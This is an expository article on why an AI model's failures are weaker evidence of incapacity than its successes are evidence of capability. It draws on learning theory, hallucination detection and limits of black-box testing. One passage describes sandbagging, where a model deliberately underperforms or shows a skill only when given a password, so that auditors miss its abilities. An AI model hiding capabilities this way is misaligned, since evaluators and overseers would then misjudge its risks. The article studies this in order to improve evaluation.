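# Inferring what an AI model cannot do from the outputs it produces

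## What counts as evidence that a model cannot do something

In a behavioural evaluation, the evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks, scores the answers, and draws a conclusion about the model from those outputs alone. Developers use these tests to compare products, scientists use them to study what language models have learned, and safety teams use them to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Safety teams often want to conclude that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. Outputs support that kind of conclusion much less directly than the conclusion that a model can do something, partly because of the way a language model produces an output.

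### From prompt to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the prompt (the input text) into tokens, and the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

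$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting outside the model. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Earlier chatbots were notorious for miscounting the occurrences of the letter r in "strawberry". Suppose a model answering this question gives "3" a score of 2, "2" a score of 1 and "4" a score of 0, and that no other token matters. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the same model with the same prompt is right about two times in three. At temperature 2 it is right 51% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the answer is always right. If the scores of "3" and "2" were swapped, the answer near zero would always be wrong, even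 though the model would still be right on about a quarter of tries at temperature 1.

### Capability and incapacity

Single outputs vary this much, so a definition of capability has to refer to a pattern of outputs. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French into English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary. Similarly, a reasonable prompt for counting letters can tell the model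 to spell the word out first but cannot mention the three r's in "strawberry". The definition, which they call informal, does not settle whether a prompt with a detailed procedure for counting letters is reasonable.

"Capability" will mean possession in this sense: reliable good performance on a stated range of tasks under some reasonable prompt. Incapacity is the absence of a capability under every reasonable prompt. If $R$ is the set of reasonable prompts, then

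- the model has the capability if there is some $p$ in $R$ with which it performs the task reliably;
- the model has the incapacity if, for every $p$ in $R$, it does not.

One working prompt establishes the capability, but an evaluator has to rule out all of $R$ to establish the incapacity. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt that is hard to find might lead to better performance. If such a prompt exists and the evaluator does not know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, sampling or further training.

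Other definitions make the negative claim easier to test. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A model that counts letters well with one prompt in a thousand would probably lack the capability under this definition but have it under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. Average performance is a sensible measure of how a product will serve ordinary users, but a poor one for a safety team, which has to worry about the single user who finds the working prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that even the broader definition does not cover skills that a model shows only after fine-tuning, a round of further training that anyone with a copy of the model could carry out.

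### Why a success weighs more than a failure

Gwern Branwen (2020), in *GPT 3*, a record of experiments with OpenAI's model of that name, wrote that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Branwen had repeatedly seen people publish failures of GPT-3 that went away with a better prompt, more examples or different sampling settings. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in the original evaluation and above 70% with better prompting. In translation from French, a prompt with ten examples did worse than a template with none, apparently because the examples looked like a narrative to continue. Branwen compares testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test, because a child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to score very high by accident.

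*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) makes the weaker claim that positive results on well-designed measures are much more reliable than negative ones. The clearest example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which an instruction such as "think step by step" leads a model to write out its reasoning. The model can then solve whole categories of mathematics and reasoning problems that it otherwise fails. Nobody, including the developer, knew that GPT-3 could do this until researchers discovered it several months after the model's broad release.

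Even a correct answer does not prove that a model has an ability. A model that says "strawberry" contains three r's may have guessed, memorised the answer to a now-famous question, or used a shortcut that happens to work for that word. Bowman warns that one success, especially a hand-picked one, is not strong evidence of a general ability. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but much of its success came from crude rules, such as treating many shared words as a sign that it does. Its scores dropped on examples where those rules failed.

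An evaluator can test for each of these possibilities. A model that guesses with a one-in-three chance on each word has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of getting ten in a row right. Invented words such as "strawberrrly" rule out a memorised answer. To detect a shortcut, the evaluator can change the word to "blueberry", which has two r's, and check that the answer changes, then change only the phrasing and check that the answer stays the same. A model instructed to "answer 3 to everything" gets "strawberry" right but fails the first check. No comparable procedure exists for failures, because the model might succeed with a prompt that nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to keep Bowman's form of the asymmetry and drop the word "prove".

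### What else can explain a failure

A model may be marked wrong because of the prompt or the answer format. Someone who asks how many r's are in "strawberry" may only want to know whether "berry" has one or two, and "2" is a fair answer to that. A scoring program that accepts only digits will mark "three" wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and answer parsing among the reasons to treat a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

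Tokens cause a subtler formatting problem. The model may receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, and so miscount them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a perceptual limitation and argues that the failure therefore does not support a strong conclusion about the model's cognitive capacities. This seems right about reasoning ability, but whether the model can count letters depends on whether it does so correctly when given some reasonable prompt, such as one with spaces between the letters.

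Chance may also explain a wrong answer, as the worked example showed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes capability in terms of the probability that a model solves a given task. It treats success as effectively impossible below a threshold near zero and reliable above a higher threshold. Many tasks fall between the two. A single wrong answer can occur in any of these three cases, though it is less likely where success is reliable.

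The model may also have failed because it was allowed too little computation. An evaluator who demands a single digit prevents the model from spelling out the word and keeping a tally. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) collects evidence that such limits affect performance. Models that write out their reasoning before answering do better on hard mathematics and science questions when they may use more tokens. An experimental model that repeats an internal computation instead of writing anything down also does better with more repetitions. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, with nothing else changed.

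Finally, the model may be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues consider two cases: a developer trains a model to hide its abilities from auditors, or a model recognises an evaluation and holds back for its own reasons. For their experiments, they built models of the first kind that show a skill only when given a password. A letter-counting model of this sort would answer "2" until the password appeared. Safety training can also hide an ability, without any deceit, when a model declines a harmful request but answers it if a user words it differently. In such cases the model has not tried to do the task, so the bad score is almost no evidence of how well it would do if it tried.

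### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge underlying an ability, from performance, how a speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who understands nothing of a Mandarin sentence lacks the underlying knowledge. Firestone (2020) gives both examples in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* and argues that researchers should apply the distinction to machines.

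Competence refers to what is inside a system, while capability, as defined above, refers to its outputs under the best reasonable prompt. The two can differ because a network may contain a sound method for a task but also memorised answers that interfere with it, and there may be no prompt that removes the interference.

The distinction would be useless if it excused every failure, and Firestone's cases suggest when a failure should count as evidence that an ability is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but poor motor control could explain that. Psychologists therefore used a task that required only looking, and found that infants stare longer at objects that float without support. Researchers applied the same strategy to chimpanzees, whose vocal tracts might have explained why they do not speak. They raised a chimpanzee called Nim among humans and taught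 him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that such a test lets one feel safer in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone finds a similar result for machines in work by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. The task offered only two possible answers, so an awkward answer format could not explain the failure. *Deflating Deflationism* states the general standard that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it.

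Researchers disagree about how generously to apply this standard. Millière and Rathkopf complain that their colleagues question the successes of language models but take the failures at face value. One study found that people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When given a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

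The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a person can recover from a slip given more time, but that "further time and resources are of no use" to a language model, a phrase that *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) repeats. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) likewise finds no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle nested clauses or agreement. Katzir's claim has not held up for language models in general, since models that reason in writing do better with more tokens. It is more plausible for a model that has to respond to a sentence at once.

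A dispute over analogies is harder to resolve. Models did well on puzzles about sequences of letters, but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program, so the drop is not evidence about analogy. Whether counting is part of the skill or a separate demand of the test depends on how one defines the skill, and collecting more outputs will not settle that. An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the range of tasks before the test. If that range includes shuffled alphabets without tools, and the model fails on them under every reasonable prompt, then it cannot do those tasks, whatever one concludes about analogy.

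### Failing to produce and failing to reject

The failures so far are all failures to produce the right output. A model can also fail to reject something, which means saying explicitly that a sentence, an answer or a problem is unacceptable or impossible. For example, it may count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but still agree with a user who insists that there are two, or give a position when someone asks where the fourth r is.

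A model that accepts an ungrammatical sentence when asked about it may still be very unlikely to write it. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one acceptable and the other not, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Hu and Frank asked the models which sentence was better, and separately compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often identified the grammatical sentence more reliably than asking the models did.

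A record of a model's rejections means little without the rate of false alarms, which are rejections of something that is in fact acceptable or solvable. For example, a model that replies "wrong" to every proposed count will reject the correct count along with the incorrect ones.

Rejections matter here because they might provide negative examples, which evaluators otherwise lack. A positive example is an item known to belong to a set, such as a task the model has done or a grammatical sentence, and a negative example is an item known to lie outside it, such as a task the model cannot do or an ungrammatical sentence. Mathematical results on learning from examples show that negative examples can settle questions that positive ones leave open. A failed task is a doubtful negative example, for the reasons above. A rejection is also a sampled output, although it looks like more direct evidence.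 A badly worded question, an unlucky draw, a tight token limit or sandbagging can distort a rejection as easily as a count of letters.

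## What mathematics says about inferring limits from examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of learning a language from examples. The model defines a language as a set of strings, so it applies to any set whose members appear one at a time, including the tasks a system can do. Gold proved that positive examples alone can leave the limits of a set undetermined, however many there are, and that adding labelled negative examples resolves this.

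### Identification in the limit

The survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) sets out the model. A learner starts with a collection of candidate sets, one of which is the target. It receives an endless stream of examples and names a candidate after each one. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it names the target every time. A collection is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every set in it, whatever order the examples come in.

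Gold considered two kinds of stream. A *text* contains only positive examples, and every member of the target eventually appears in it, in any order and with any number of repeats. An *informant* contains every possible item, each correctly labeled as a member or non-member.

The learner does not have to signal that it has finished, and Lange and colleagues point out that there is in general no way to decide whether its current guess is final. This is a weak standard of success, so a proof that a learner cannot meet it also rules out meeting any stricter version.

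### How long a sum can the system add?

Suppose that a system adds pairs of whole numbers, and that a system that can add numbers of one length can also add all shorter ones. The lengths it can handle, in digits, then form one of the sets

$$L_1=\{1\},\quad L_2=\{1,2\},\quad L_3=\{1,2,3\},\ \dots$$

or, if the system has no limit, the set of all positive whole numbers, $L_\infty=\{1,2,3,\dots\}$.

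No learner that sees only successes can identify this collection. Imagine an adversary who chooses the stream as follows.

1. The adversary shows the length 1 over and over. If this went on forever it would be a text for $L_1$, so a successful learner must at some point guess $L_1$.
2. As soon as it does, the adversary shows the length 2 over and over. The stream now looks like a text for $L_2$, so the learner must at some point switch to $L_2$.
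3. The adversary carries on in the same way with 3, 4 and every later length.

If the learner ever stops switching its guess, the adversary repeats the current length forever and the learner fails on a finite set. If it always switches, every length eventually appears, so the stream is a text for $L_\infty$ and the learner never settles on a guess. The argument holds however much memory or computing power the learner has.

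A learner can still succeed on part of the collection. One that always guesses the longest length seen so far will eventually be right about every system with a limit, but never about a system without one. One that always guesses $L_\infty$ will be right only about a system without a limit. De Marcken (1996) gives the underlying reason in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, a thesis on how children might learn words: a learner whose guess is too large never receives correcting evidence. No successful addition can rule out $L_\infty$, whereas a guess of $L_8$ fails as soon as the system adds two nine-digit numbers.

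Now suppose the learner gets one reliable negative example: the system cannot add twelve-digit numbers. This rules out $L_\infty$ and every finite set from $L_{12}$ upwards. Only eleven candidates are left, and the longest length seen so far will eventually be the right answer. A learner with an informant can therefore identify every set in the collection by guessing $L_\infty$ until the first negative example arrives, and after that guessing the set for the longest successful length so far.

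Labels do the same for any countable collection, meaning one whose sets can be put in a numbered list. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states this theorem of Gold's. The learner names the first set on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Only finitely many sets come before the target, and each differs from the target on some item. Once the label for that item arrives, the learner rules that set out for good.

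Letting the learner name two sets at once also helps. In the addition example, it can always name $L_\infty$ and the set whose limit is the longest length seen, and one of the two will eventually be right. Someone reading the two guesses still cannot tell which one is right, so the only difficulty in this example is telling whether a limit exists. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives a harder case, a collection of sets of integers on which every learner fails even with two guesses.

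### When successes are enough

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning from positive examples in 1980. Every set $L$ in the collection $\mathcal{C}$ must have a finite subset $T$, which Angluin called a tell-tale, such that

$$\text{no } L' \in \mathcal{C} \text{ satisfies } T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

In words, no smaller candidate inside $L$ contains all of $T$. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess $L$ without risking a guess that is too large. In the addition example, $L_\infty$ has no tell-tale, because any finite list of lengths has a longest entry $m$, and the smaller set $L_m$ contains the whole list.

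By contrast, a learner can identify the set of multiples of a whole number from examples. Let $M_i=\{i,2i,3i,\dots\}$, and let the collection contain $M_i$ for every positive whole number $i$. The learner always guesses the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. If the stream begins 12, 18, 6, 30, it guesses $M_{12}$ twice and then $M_6$. Every text for $M_6$ contains 6 and nothing smaller, so the guess never changes once 6 has appeared. The tell-tale of $M_i$ is $\{i\}$, because any $M_j$ that contains $i$ also contains every multiple of $i$ and so cannot be a proper subset of $M_i$.

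These sets are infinite and many of them contain others, yet a learner can identify them from positive examples. One reason is that each item belongs to only finitely many candidates, a property Angluin called finite thickness. The number 12 belongs to six of the $M_i$, one for each of its divisors, whereas the length 12 belongs to $L_{12}$, $L_{13}$ and every later set. Finite thickness is sufficient but not necessary for learning from text.

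So an evaluator who knows enough about where limits can fall can infer a limit from successes alone. For example, one nine-digit sum is enough to distinguish a program with no limit on length from a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display. De Marcken describes similar proposals from linguists, who explain how children learn grammar with little correction by suggesting that children consider only a narrow class of grammars that positive examples can identify. Nobody has a comparable list of possible limits for a language model, which may add most twelve-digit numbers correctly but get a few short sums wrong.

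Even where Angluin's condition holds, identification depends on a complete and accurate record. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) gives collections that are identifiable when every member of the target set eventually appears, but not when some members never do. With the multiples, a stream of 4, 8, 12, … could be a partial record of $M_2$ or a full record of $M_4$. Every real test suite is a partial record, because some of the outputs the model can produce never appear in it.

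One wrong example can also make a limit impossible to infer. Li and colleagues consider sets that contain everything except a single item, which for an evaluator would be systems that can do every task but one. From an accurate record of successes, a learner can eventually find the exception by always naming the first task on a fixed list that has not yet appeared. But if the record may contain one false success, such as a lucky guess or a scoring error, a record in which every task appears fits all of these systems equally well, and no learner can tell them apart.

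Their main subject is a weaker kind of negative information, in which the learner sees pairs of items and knows that exactly one item in each pair belongs to the target, but not which one. Such pairs are more useful than a list of successes for learning the systems with one exception. Every correct pair contains the exception, so the learner can identify it from two different pairs, and can tolerate any finite number of wrong pairs. The pairs are less useful than successes for distinguishing two systems that have no tasks in common. A single success is enough to tell those systems apart, but pairs containing one task from each fit both.

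### Producing true statements and detecting false ones

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed Gold's task so that the learner only has to produce new members of the target, not name it. They proved that this is possible from positive examples for every countable collection of infinite sets. Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 upwards, from −1 upwards, from −2 upwards and so on, together with the set of all integers. This is a growing chain like the one in the addition example, so no learner can always identify the target. But a program that always adds one to the largest number it has seen will produce correct new members forever, even though it has no information about the target's lower limit.

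In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether detecting hallucinations (convincing but false outputs) is as easy as producing true outputs or as hard as identification. They describe detection as a game.

- There is a countable list of candidate sets of statements. Each one contains everything that is true in one possible world.
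- An adversary picks the true set $K$ from the list, the order in which its statements will appear, and a set $G$ of statements that the language model produces. $G$ can be any set of statements at all.
- At each step the detector sees one more true statement. It may then ask, for finitely many statements, whether the model produces them.
- The detector declares whether the model hallucinates, which means that $G$ contains something outside $K$. It succeeds if its verdict is correct from some point on.

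Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector exists for a collection exactly when the collection is identifiable from positive examples. They did this by showing how to convert a detector into an identification algorithm, and vice versa.

Suppose first that there is an identifier. The detector feeds it the true statements and treats its current guess as the set of all true statements. At step $t$, the detector goes through the first $t$ statements in a fixed list of all statements and checks whether the model produces any that lie outside the guess. After finitely many steps, the guess is correct and stays correct. From then on, if the model produces no false statements, the check finds none. If the model does produce a false statement, the check reaches it after finitely many steps and finds it at every later step.

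The other direction builds an identifier from a detector. At step $t$, the identifier keeps those of the first $t$ candidates on the list that contain every true statement seen so far. It then runs the detector on each of them, as though that candidate were the set of things a model says, and outputs the earliest one that passes. A candidate that lacks some true statement is removed when that statement appears. If a candidate contains all the truths and some falsehoods, this filter never removes it, but the detector eventually flags it. The true set passes, so the identifier settles on it.

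The addition example shows what goes wrong when a collection is not identifiable. Suppose the statements are numbered, and only the first $n$ are true in world $n$, while all of them are true in one further world. The model produces every statement. The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly until the detector declares that the model hallucinates, as it must if world 1 is the real one. The adversary then does the same with statement 2, and so on through all the statements. Every statement is therefore true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has wrongly declared that it does infinitely many times.

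With labelled false statements, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector checks whether the model produces any of the statements labelled false so far. If it does, the detector reports that the model hallucinates, and otherwise it reports that the model does not. Every false statement eventually appears with its label, so the detector eventually finds any that the model produces. The procedure does not use the list of possible worlds. A report of hallucination is certain as soon as the detector makes it, but a report of no hallucination is always provisional because the model may produce a false statement that has not yet appeared with its label.

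Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" for detecting hallucinations, and they cite experiments in which language models were poor at finding errors in other models' answers. Their theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because some collections, including the multiples of $i$, do not need negative examples. The theorem does not establish whether the true statements about the real world belong to a collection that needs them.

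The detection game also differs from testing a model's abilities. In the game, the detector can inspect the model's outputs but does not know the truth. Someone who tests a model on addition can check any sum but does not know which sums the model can do. The target $K$ in that case is the set of tasks the model can do. An expert can label a statement false by checking the facts, but cannot label a task as beyond a model in the same way, because the only evidence is the model's own failures.

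### Asking questions instead of waiting for examples

The learners described so far take whatever examples they get, but an evaluator can choose a task and see what the model does with it. Angluin's 1987 paper on regular sets studies learners that can also choose what to ask, and *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several types of question, two of which are relevant here.

- A *membership query* asks whether a particular item belongs to the target. The answer is yes or no.
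- An *equivalence query* proposes a complete description of the target. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, which is an item that the description wrongly includes or wrongly leaves out.

Angluin illustrates two kinds of query with poker. Someone learning the ranking of hands can make a membership query by asking whether one particular hand beats another. The learner can also propose a rule, such as that a hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher rejects this rule with a counterexample, a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

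Angluin's 1987 algorithm uses both types of query to learn any regular set exactly. A regular set is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and reads a string one symbol at a time. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Unlike a learner in Gold's model, the algorithm stops, and its final answer is known to be correct.

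The learner stops because an equivalence query is answered yes. Membership queries alone can be impractically slow. Suppose the target is a single unknown string of $n$ binary digits. An adversary can answer no to every membership query while at least two candidate strings remain, so the learner may need $2^n-1$ questions, about 1.1 trillion when $n$ is 40. If the possible lengths have no upper bound, as in the addition example, membership queries may never identify the target, since a system that correctly adds numbers of every length up to a thousand digits might fail at 1,001.

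No one can answer an equivalence query about a deployed language model, because confirming that it can do exactly the tasks on a given list would require already knowing everything it can do. The developer has the model's weights, but no known method turns them into a complete list of its abilities. Angluin saw a milder form of this problem in human experts, who can classify individual cases but may not be able to say whether a general description is right.

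Angluin's substitute is random testing. Instead of asking the $i$-th equivalence query, the learner draws

$$q_i=\left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

random items with correct labels and compares them with the proposed description. Any mismatch serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the description. The chance of ending with a description that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ or more of the items is then at most $\delta$. For $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, the first equivalence query becomes 369 random tests and the second 439. The learner no longer knows that the description is exactly right, and the fraction refers to items as the random draw produces them, so a mistake on very rare items may go unnoticed.

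### Testing average performance

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out what a finite number of tests can establish about a larger family of tasks. It defines a task as a way of drawing questions together with a judge that scores the answers, and a capability as any quantity that depends only on how the model's scores are distributed on the tasks in the family. Examples are the average error on each task and the worst error on any of them. In the paper's addition example, each pair of numbers $(a,b)$ is a separate task, and the judge marks any answer other than $a+b$ as an error.

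This definition allows for degrees of capability, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues' definition treats a capability as either present or absent. It also leaves out the search for a better prompt, because the wording is part of the question. A model that fails with the given wording has failed the task even if other wording would have helped.

Average performance is comparatively easy to measure. If test questions are drawn at random from those the model will face in use, then by Hoeffding's inequality, 738 questions are enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how many possible questions there are or on how the model works.

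The draws must be fresh. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) considers a model that may have seen the test questions in training. Its answers to those questions then accurately reflect its performance in use only if a small number of questions make up nearly all of that use. In Talwar's example, many passengers ask a transit agency's chatbot what a monthly pass costs, and a memorised answer serves them well. Long sums are the opposite case, because the same sum rarely comes up twice.

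Wu and colleagues then ask for accurate estimates in several environments at once, such as different groups of users. With $m$ environments that have nothing in common, an evaluator needs on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests, which is hardly better than testing each one separately. If the environments overlap, one shared pool of questions can serve them all. The evaluator draws from the pool and reweights the results, so that a question twice as common in one environment as in the pool counts double there. Let $p_i(z)$ be the probability of question $z$ in environment $i$, and $q(z)$ its probability in the pool. The quantity that matters is

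$$V=\min_q\,\max_i\,\sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2,$$

which is small when some pool resembles every environment reasonably well. The number of tests needed is then at most on the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose the pool is a whole question bank, and each of 1,000 groups of users draws its questions evenly from its own half of the bank. Every question is either twice as common in a group as in the pool or absent from that group, so each squared term is 1 and $V$ is at most 1. The number of tests then grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, about 7 here, instead of with the number of groups. Wu and colleagues also prove that the logarithm is unavoidable.

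Sums of different lengths do not overlap. If each of $m$ lengths is an environment, the best pool gives them equal shares, $V$ is $m-1$, and the shared pool saves nothing. Accuracy on twenty-digit sums does not constrain accuracy on twenty-one-digit sums unless the evaluator assumes something about how the model adds. Without a maximum length, no finite number of tests covers every length.

### Testing every case

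Some claims concern every case and not the average, for example that a model always adds correctly or never follows a certain kind of instruction. Wu and colleagues prove that behavioural evaluation cannot in general establish such claims. They represent the model's errors by a function $f$ on strings of $n$ binary digits, with $f(x)=1$ if the model gets problem $x$ wrong. The evaluator may ask about any problems, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers, and must estimate the total number of errors to within $M$. If the number of questions $T$ satisfies

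$$T\,(2M+1)\le 2^{\,n-2},$$

no method succeeds with probability two thirds for every possible model.

The proof compares a model that makes no errors with one that errs only on a block of $2M+1$ consecutive problems at a random position. The chance that any of $T$ questions lands in the block is at most $T(2M+1)/2^n$, which the condition keeps to 1/4 or less. If none does, the evaluator sees only correct answers from either model. An estimate of $M$ or below is then too low for the model with the block, and a higher one is too high for the perfect model. If each model is equally likely, the evaluator is wrong with probability at least 3/8.

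Limiting a model's size does not rule out errors hidden in this way, because the model with the block needs only two comparisons to check whether a problem lies between the block's start and end. The theorem therefore holds even for small Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them.

To get a sense of the numbers, consider all the sums of two numbers between 0 and 1,048,575. Each number takes twenty binary digits, so there are $2^{40}$ problems, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose that a model gets 1,000 of them wrong. Its error rate is then about one in a billion. A million random tests find at least one error with probability

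$$1-\left(1-\frac{1000}{2^{40}}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0009,$$

or about 0.1%. An even chance of finding one takes about 760 million tests. Choosing the questions cleverly does not help much in the worst case. With $M=500$, the condition in the theorem holds for up to about 275 million questions.

The argument works equally well with right and wrong exchanged. Let the $2^{40}$ strings be different prompts for one dangerous task, and suppose the model succeeds with 1,000 of them and fails with the rest. A million random prompts would almost certainly produce a million failures, and the model would look like one that lacks the capability. Incapacity is defined as failure with every reasonable prompt. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about unsafe behaviour that appears only in situations that tests rarely reach. If the number of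 tests multiplied by the chance of reaching such a situation stays small, outputs alone cannot give a reliable estimate of the risk. Access to the inside of the model can make a reliable estimate possible.

Both results concern the worst case, but known structure can make the problem easy. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether an odd number of certain digits in a string are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, twenty random tests will expose a wrong one about 999,999 times in a million.

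Talwar uses a related idea, the self-corrector, which Manuel Blum and colleagues developed for checking programs. To check a model's answer to $a+b$, one can pick random numbers $r$ and $s$, ask the model for $(a+r)+(b+s)$ and for $r+s$, and subtract the second answer from the first. If the model is right about most sums, the result is probably correct even where its direct answer to $a+b$ is wrong. This works because the answer to one sum can be calculated from the answers to others. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between the prompts for a dangerous task.

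### Adversaries, unlimited time and perfect labels

Gold's adversary presents the examples in the most misleading order possible, but test results seldom fall into such an order by chance. Drawing the examples at random does not solve the problem by itself, and Karbasi and colleagues note that their results also hold for random data. Knowing how often each example should appear does help. De Marcken uses this idea in a theory of language learning where the learner prefers the grammar that gives the highest probability to the sentences it has heard. Similarly, suppose half of a system's recorded successes would be sums of more than ten digits if it had no limit. A hundred recorded successes that are all shorter are then strong evidence of a limit, even though every one is a positive example. A model that sandbags is closer to Gold's adversary, because its outputs depend on what it is hiding.

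Assuming unlimited time makes the impossibility results stronger and the positive results weaker. A learner that fails with endless data also fails with a finite amount. But a learner that succeeds in the limit may need more examples than anyone could collect, and it doesn't indicate when it has found the right answer. Gold's method of going through a list of candidates has this problem because the right one may be extremely far down the list. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a hallucination detector would need.

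The assumption of perfect labels is the hardest to meet in practice. Suppose that a system can add numbers of any length but makes a mistake on the only twelve-digit sum it receives, and the evaluator records that it cannot add twelve-digit numbers. Gold's learner would conclude that the limit is eleven digits. A later correct answer with twelve or more digits would reveal the error, but an evaluator who sees no point in trying sums that long will never get one. Karbasi and colleagues list noisy negative examples as an open problem even for their own setting, where experts can check the facts. When the labels come from a language model's answers, some of the noise comes from random sampling, and asking the same question again can reduce it.

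## Repeated sampling of the same question

A language model's answers are sampled at random, so an evaluator who gets a wrong answer can ask the same question again, a thousand times if necessary. A long run of failures is much stronger evidence that the model cannot answer the question than a single failure is.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each try, independently of the other tries. It fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. An evaluator who has seen $n$ failures and no success can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is

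$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 10 failures, the success rate could still be 26%, and after 100 it could be about 3%. After 1,000 it could be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 correct answers if people asked the question a million times. Lowering this upper bound to one in a million takes about three million failures.

The bound holds only for the prompt that the evaluator used. A thousand wrong counts of the r's in "strawberry" do not limit how often the model might succeed when the prompt puts spaces between the letters. If the evaluator spreads the tries over many randomly chosen prompts, the bound applies to the average success rate across prompts chosen that way. The evaluator can still miss a rare prompt that always works, so sampling cannot certify that the model fails in every case.

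The sampling settings also affect what repeated sampling can reveal. Near temperature zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so a thousand tries reveal little more than one. Many evaluators also use a cut-off called top-p. With top-p at 0.95, the program keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A correct answer that needs any other token will never appear, however many times the evaluator asks.

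### The chance of at least one success

The same reasoning gives the chance that a model succeeds at least once in $k$ tries. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Success rate on one try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

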